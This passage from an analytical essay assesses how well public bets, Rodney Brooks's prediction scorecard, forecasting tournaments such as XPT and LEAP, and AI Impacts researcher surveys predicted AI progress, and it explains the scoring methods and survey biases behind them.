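If the judges reject the books and screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. With a 90% chance at each, he would have only a 43% chance of getting them all if the tasks were independent. His chance would be higher in practice, because a more reliable model would do better on most of them at once, but the threshold is still demanding. At his odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him 17% (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). The site also showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, so the forecasts depend heavily on how many of his challenges an AI must meet.

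### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has kept the longest public record of this kind. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. For most he named a year by which something would happen or before which it would not. He leaves the original text alone and marks each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. These are some of the main ones, with the position as he gave it in 2026:

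| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco since 2024, with remote human help |
| A robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
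| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |

Brooks predicted slow progress in robotics, and his dates have held up very well, though he now thinks many of them were too early. The car industry's predictions did far worse. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives were making in 2017. Eighteen had come due, and none had come true.

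The San Francisco taxis are Brooks's most doubtful entry. He concedes that Waymo offers what looks and feels like the service he predicted, eight years early, but he does not count this as a miss because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. Brooks (2025) created a category for such cases, "hemming and hawing", in which a company appears to have delivered something but people are secretly helping. He has a point about the technology, since Waymos blocked intersections during San Francisco's December 2025 power failure while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Yet passengers do ride across the city with nobody at the wheel, and his 2018 entry did not mention remote help.

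In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) relaxed the definition to include remotely assisted taxis for his prediction about 50 cities, which holds under either definition. He kept the strict definition for the prediction that would have been eight years off under the looser one. He also scored seven predictions before their dates, which left 19 open, and dropped the long tables.

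Brooks answers "no and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that the next big thing beyond deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. The paper behind today's language models appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are deep learning on a larger scale, not something beyond it, so a stricter grader would give him credit only for the date.

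Most of his "not before" predictions can be wrong only if the event happens before the date he gave. His "not before 2036" for a Mars colony will count as correct even if nobody ever builds one, and he expects to mark it "not wrong" although he now considers it wildly optimistic. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him. His list also covers only what he thought to include, and none of his AI entries concerned mathematics or programming, where the largest surprises came.

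### Why bets settle so little

A few public bets cannot separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, and count each doubling of the odds in his favour as one bit of evidence. On a question like the olympiad, he gains one bit 16% of the time and loses about 0.13 bits otherwise, an average gain of 0.05 bits. Odds of 10 to 1 take 3.3 bits, so he and Christiano, who struggled to find one question of this kind, would need about 67 unrelated ones.

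Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on bets partly because the disagreements that matter most are the hardest to bet on. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth before any catastrophe, but if Yudkowsky had won, he would have had almost no time to collect before the world ended. Ordinary long-term bets have a milder problem, which is that they tie up money. In 2022, a trader in the olympiad market thought the price was wrong but expected his money to be locked up for years.

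Publicity also distorts the odds. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the 10-to-1 terms, which he had good reason to accept whether he thought his chance of winning was 15% or 95%. Both men will also donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Brundage's confidence is probably real, but a bet meant to contribute to public debate is a poor way to measure it to the nearest ten percentage points.

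Even careful wording leaves room for dispute. Yudkowsky originally said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano required a system built before the July 2025 olympiad. On the Manifold page, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said that only the 2025 olympiad would count. If an AI had first reached gold that November, both men could have claimed to have won, but the July results met Christiano's stricter terms.

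## Forecasting tournaments: experts against generalist forecasters

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to dozens or hundreds of people, whereas a bet usually compares two people on one question. Tournaments record answers before the outcomes are known and reward accuracy, so they can test whether AI experts predict AI progress better than superforecasters, whose proven record is mostly on world affairs.

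Four contests have asked enough questions about AI to be worth scoring. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran one on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022. In late 2024 the online publication AI Digest opened a survey about the coming year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned the same people roughly every month since June 2025. These are some of the main forecasts, with medians for every contest except XPT:

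| Contest | Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| XPT | 2022 | Chance of AI olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI Digest | From late 2024 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
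| AI Digest | From late 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest | From late 2024 | Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest | From late 2024 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest | From late 2024 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest | From late 2024 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
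| AI Digest | From late 2024 | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

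### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley released the MATH benchmark in January 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of it. That August, Steinhardt asked Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva then scored 50.3%. The MMLU result was also far out in the tail of their forecast distribution. On the other two benchmarks, models improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

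Steinhardt was initially surprised by how optimistic the forecasters were about MATH. They expected a score above 50% by 2025, and he knew that most people would get less than half the problems right. He later concluded that his own forecast would have been worse than theirs, and that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, since he usually expected faster progress than his colleagues did. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But his colleagues had not written down forecasts, so this first comparison of experts with generalists depends on his impression of their views.

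Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question resolved. Had the paper come out a day later, the best MATH score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss therefore partly reflects the timing of the release, not just how badly forecasters understood AI. But a longer-range forecast also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be no higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

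In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, but two questions are too few to show that a forecaster is calibrated.

He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed improvements that might add about 14 points to the MATH score, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data as well. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models. The rules helped his MATH forecast a little, because they excluded a version of the winning method that was trained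 on disallowed data and scored about ten points higher.

The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models should give 74.2%. A good knowledge of published research was enough to make a better forecast.

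### Superforecasters and experts in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields because the tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and could revise them. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, and also rewarded persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed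 the other's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises a report in which the institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given the result on MATH a probability of 9.3%, and experts 21.4%. For MMLU the figures were 7.2% and 25%, and for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, they were 20.1% and 43.5%. Across these three results and the olympiad gold medal, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

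Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by much less. The likelihood ratios in the experts' favour, worked out as for the olympiad bet, are about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the gold medal. If the four were independent, we could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four results overlap as evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have expected all four. Treating them as a single question gives a ratio of only about 3, the typical value for one of them. Treating them as independent gives a higher ratio, which would be strong evidence for the experts. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, probably closer to 3.

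Some of the experts' advantage came from learning about new results sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. The experts did not make this mistake, possibly just because they already knew about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round. One participant later said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's result months before the public did. Generalists could close part of a gap like this by reading the latest results, but not the part that comes from seeing unpublished work.

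Discussion did change minds on at least one question, and it made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Participants had to predict the cost of the most expensive training run by 2030. The experts started far above the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts substantially after discussion. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence reported final forecasts of roughly $100 million to $180 million and called them massive underestimates. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, more than 500 times the higher figure, so the forecasts have almost no chance of being right.

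Although the experts were more accurate on AI, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts' larger errors on some climate questions may help explain why their lead on AI didn't show up in the total. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

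The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, and they were closer to the truth in AI but further from it in climate. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so one group's personal optimism doesn't explain the pattern. But people may tend to enter a field because they believe in its prospects. If so, some of the AI experts' success came from optimism that happened to match the field's progress. The tournament results can't show how much came from optimism and how much from real insight, because AI progressed quickly throughout the period. Forecasts for a period of slow AI progress would be a better test.

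Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on the MATH benchmark, so a forecaster's average score over all 38 questions is weak evidence of how far to trust their AI forecasts.

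### Two forecasts of the same benchmark

AI Digest and LEAP both asked participants to predict the best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The benchmark consists of several hundred unpublished problems, most of which take expert mathematicians hours or days. AI Digest's median forecast was 40%, which was almost exactly right. LEAP's experts answered several months later, with more recent results available, but their median forecast was 31%.

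LEAP's forecasters had stronger credentials than AI Digest's. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half the computer scientists are professors. AI Digest's 421 entrants, who competed for places on a leaderboard, came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the entrants as fairly junior. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030.

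The entrants' enthusiasm probably helped, but AI Digest and LEAP also gave forecasters different baselines. AI Digest showed a score of 24%, from OpenAI's own tests of o3, while LEAP showed 19%, from Epoch AI's tests of a related model. Epoch's figure was the more suitable baseline because Epoch's stricter tests determined the outcome, yet the forecasters who saw it did worse. If forecasters partly anchor on the number they are shown, an inflated baseline can offset a tendency to forecast too low.

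AI Digest's good median also combines two errors that cancelled out. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. According to Epoch, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was about 10% above. The later group slightly over-reacted to a single striking result, whereas AI forecasters are usually criticized for under-reacting.

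Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. Many entrants argued that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved and that companies train their models specifically for this one. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The entrants' Cybench forecasts were about 20 points too low. Some thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

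Survey entrants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

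The entrants were better calibrated than Hypermind's forecasters. Fewer than half of the entrants gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 81% of these ranges did contain it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Epoch later corrected the OSWorld score upwards, which may slightly lower the benchmark figure.

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was about $14 billion too low because entrants were given an outdated baseline and underestimated growth. AI Digest told them that the three companies were earning at a rate of $4.7 billion a year, a figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The forecast therefore implied growth of about 3.4 times. The true starting rate was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given $21.8 billion, so the old baseline explains about $6 billion of the error. The rest arose because revenue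 grew 4.8 times in a year. Hardly any entrants had predicted this, although the group expected AI to transform the world within fifteen years.

### What LEAP's panel expected next

LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year for about twelve surveys and superforecasters $1,000, and offers prizes for accuracy. On most numerical questions, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single figure. If a forecaster names *q* as her percentile of level *τ* (0.75 for the 75th) and the outcome is *y*, her penalty is:

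*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is below

When a forecaster reports *q* as her 75th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large if the outcome is above *q* as if it is below. For any percentile, written as a fraction *τ*, raising *q* slightly lowers her penalty by *τ* per point if the outcome is higher and raises it by 1 − *τ* per point if the outcome is lower. These effects balance when she thinks the chance of a lower outcome is *τ*, so she does best by reporting her real percentile.

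For FrontierMath at the end of 2027, the experts' median forecasts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 38%, 55% and 70%, and the public's were 28%, 38% and 50%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. If it stayed there until the end of 2027, the penalties on the three percentiles would add up to 51.5 for the experts and 77.5 for the public. The experts clearly did better, but their 75th percentile was 24 points below the reported score with fifteen months to go. That score had also passed their 75th percentile for the end of 2030, 93%.

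The panellists often gave good explanations for their forecasts. Those with high forecasts noted that scores on older benchmarks had risen from low to near-perfect in about three years, and that mathematics has checkable answers to train on. Those with low forecasts pointed to a shortage of high-quality mathematical data, and one mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics. Another doubted that companies were focused on mathematics at all.

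The panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year later. If the institute accepts it, the 60% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The question was lenient, though, because it left another fourteen years for the event to happen. Among members of the public for whom the institute had earlier accuracy scores, the less accurate forecasters tended to give higher probabilities. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that general forecasting skill did not help here.

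Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro passed the experts' forecasts within weeks of the survey closing on 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, which the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. These scores are imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems. The expert forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving about two of them, while GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% would mean eight. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A few lucky solutions can therefore change the score substantially, though luck is unlikely to explain a rise from one to eight.

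In April and May 2026 the institute asked people to predict what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

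The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured over the previous years. But the median expert expected the time horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030. From 3.4 hours, that is one and a quarter doublings in three to four years, or one every two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, but the panel seems to have expected the trend to continue to the end of the year and then slow by a factor of four or five, though the data they had showed no sign of slowing. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour mark, which is much closer to the trend.

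Revenue again grew faster than forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's own forecasts were better than the panel's but also mostly too slow. He forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and counts both as clear misses. (The panel's FrontierMath question asked about 2025 and 2027, not 2026, so he may have meant the 32% for 2025.) He forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. His forecasts for time horizon, revenue and the share of work done with AI's help were within his stated ranges or looked likely to be. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, might turn out too high. He also published informal forecasts in March 2025, before joining the panel, and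 judges about half of them too slow.

### Have the superforecasters caught up?

LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so it can measure revisions directly instead of relying on memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this could help separate real updating from noise. The first repeated question asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

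Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did over nine months, closing half the gap between the two groups. The institute defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work at an affordable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median superforecaster now expected this in 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert, who expected it in 2050.

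Those dates are earlier than the overall medians would be, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that it happens this century reaches an overall chance of 50% at the date when her conditional chance is 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so someone with those numbers would have an overall median in the late 2050s.

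Average answers also hide large differences within each group. Over the same nine months of news, about three-quarters of the people who answered the impact question twice stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Answers differed little between types of expert. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of them, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

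It was reasonable in 2022 to prefer AI experts to superforecasters on AI benchmarks, but by 2026 there was much less support for that preference. Todd still finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most over the previous eighteen months, but their forecasts on the newest question about time horizons were closer to the trend than the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters also spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the experts.

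### Interfaces, prizes and wording

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasters had to appear more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety's forecast had no such limit and was also much too low, so the limit can explain some of the overconfidence but not the low medians.

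The prizes were small, and some came years later. An XPT participant who thought carefully about 2030 would wait about eight years for any reward. That might explain careless answers, but careless answers should be wrong in both directions, unless people who are short of time stay near the current score. On Hypermind and LEAP, the organisers displayed that score, which is always too low as a forecast for a fast-rising benchmark. Steinhardt thought even modest incentives helped. The experts in XPT did much better than he had expected from casual conversations with colleagues, and he attributed part of this to the fact that they had to write down numbers for a reward.

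One of LEAP's best-known results had a more serious problem. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding cures for cancer. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. They should answer 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is more than double the probability they give to rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake and argues that many panellists probably also misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The benchmark forecasts are unaffected,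 since the institute asked for those scores directly.

### Benchmark scores and usefulness

Most of the questions that have resolved were about benchmarks, which are easy to score but may be poor measures of how useful AI is. RE-Bench, for example, consists of well-defined machine-learning tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean rather than how fast the scores will rise.

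Accuracy on short-term questions can't settle disagreements about the long term. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on the benchmarks. Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100.

Forecasters have a mixed record on the few direct measures of AI's use, and the evidence covers only a year or two. They underestimated AI revenue in both 2025 and 2026. Most of LEAP's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but Todd reports that the figure was 5.7%. AI Digest's entrants overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he says they were right.

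LEAP's question on driverless taxis should eventually provide a better test, because it concerns a service that people pay for and the groups disagree. Experts expect driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while superforecasters expect 8%. The share was about 0.3% at the end of 2024.

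## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to nearly the whole AI research field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The surveys aimed to find out what the field as a whole expects, whereas forecasting tournaments select a few hundred forecasters, many of whom do no technical work on AI.

The best-known earlier poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was much smaller. It reported the answers of 170 people, most of them reached through conferences and an AI association in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical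 person, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. One of the conferences was about artificial general intelligence, so it probably drew few people who thought the goal was unachievable.

### Who answers

AI Impacts selects experts by publication record rather than reputation. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's feelings about the dangers of AI would not affect who took part. About 15% responded. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had more respondents but a response rate of 4%.

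The answers of the 85% who did not respond could still change the result. When Grace (2024) presented the findings in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might never have opened the survey. Suppose respondents on average gave a 50% chance of some event by a certain year, and those who did not respond would have said 40%. The true average for the field would then be 41.5%, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not reveal the error.

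AI Impacts had no forecasts from the people who did not respond to its 2023 survey, but it could look up their backgrounds. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. These researchers also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the forecast date forward by less than a year, even if 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia.

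*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that these surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to work in it. Even a perfect response rate would not remove this bias. The bias would make researchers' predicted dates too early, so it can't explain the cases below where they were far too late.

### From three answers to a curve

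Respondents to the HLMI question estimate when it will be feasible for machines to do every task, even if nobody adopts them, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Half the respondents, chosen at random, give the number of years until they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

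Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves for waiting times, with density

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) × *θ*^*k*)

where *t* is the number of years after the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it, and Γ(*k*) makes the total probability equal to 1. Take a researcher who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.5 years reaches those probabilities after 4.8, 19.5 and 51.6 years, which is a close match. It also supplies a number she never gave, a 25% chance within ten years.

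Finally, Grace and colleagues average the curves by taking, for each year, the mean of everyone's probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. The published median date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. It can differ from the year by which half the researchers expect HLMI, though readers often treat the two as the same. If three researchers give 95%, 45% and 10% for the same year, the mean is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then.

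Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the fitted forecast can't reflect a researcher's view that HLMI might never arrive. The curves also can't assign any probability to the past. If a researcher's furthest answer is for 50 years' time, their fitted probability for 2150 comes entirely from the formula. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Other reasonable choices would give different dates from the same answers.

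These are the pooled dates for HLMI and for "full automation of labor", a closely related question about occupations:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | No date in the published summary | No date in the published summary |

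AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey only in 2026. The 2023 survey was much larger, so *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is wrong to call the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. Todd describes the respondents as "over 1,000" researchers, which is consistent with 1,580. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, each milestone question, such as when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, got around 250 answers. With the same design, 1,580 respondents would have supplied roughly 150 answers per question.

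Individual forecasts varied widely, though researchers may not realise it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and only 10% said "a lot".

### Before and after ChatGPT

The timing of AI Impacts' surveys happened to be almost ideal for measuring the effect of ChatGPT. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before ChatGPT's release. The next one ran in October 2023, fourteen months later according to AI Impacts, after GPT-4 and several competitors had appeared. The questions were almost identical, and the pooled date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047.

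Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, but researchers had probably responded to some of the progress in that time. Forecasters who believed in a constant yearly chance and had learned nothing since 2016 would have kept the median 45 years away, which would have put it at 2067 by 2022. Measured this way, the forecast moved about seven years earlier over those six years, then about fourteen years earlier in little more than a year.

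Random variation does not plausibly explain the change. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents in 2023, and the predicted date for full automation of labor also moved earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the shift in the full-automation date among respondents given the fixed-probabilities version, and found a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 200 times.

The more serious problem is that different people answered each survey. The population of AI authors turns over quickly, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. Someone who joined the field because of large language models probably expects more from them than someone who joined to work on hand-designed systems. The average forecast can therefore change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of one year's respondents expect HLMI around 2040 and half expect it around 2080.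 If three-quarters of the next year's respondents expect the earlier date, the pooled forecast will move much earlier, and journalists could wrongly report that experts had changed their minds.

AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. Differences in where respondents had studied don't explain much either. If the share educated in Asia had risen by 20 percentage points, the 11-year gap between their forecasts and those of other respondents would account for a shift of about two years, and no change in that share could account for the full 13-year shift. A change in some unmeasured trait, such as how closely respondents follow language models, is harder to rule out.

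Baobao Zhang and colleagues had already addressed this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress*, based on a survey in late 2019. They recontacted people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and also questioned new respondents. Any difference between one researcher's two answers can't be due to a change in who took part, so it is a revision, although people willing to answer twice may be unusual. The new respondents held much the same views as the 2016 sample, giving a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. But the survey predates GPT-3, so it measures revisions in a quiet period. An equivalent study for 2022 and 2023 would have required recontacting the 738 people who answered in 2022.

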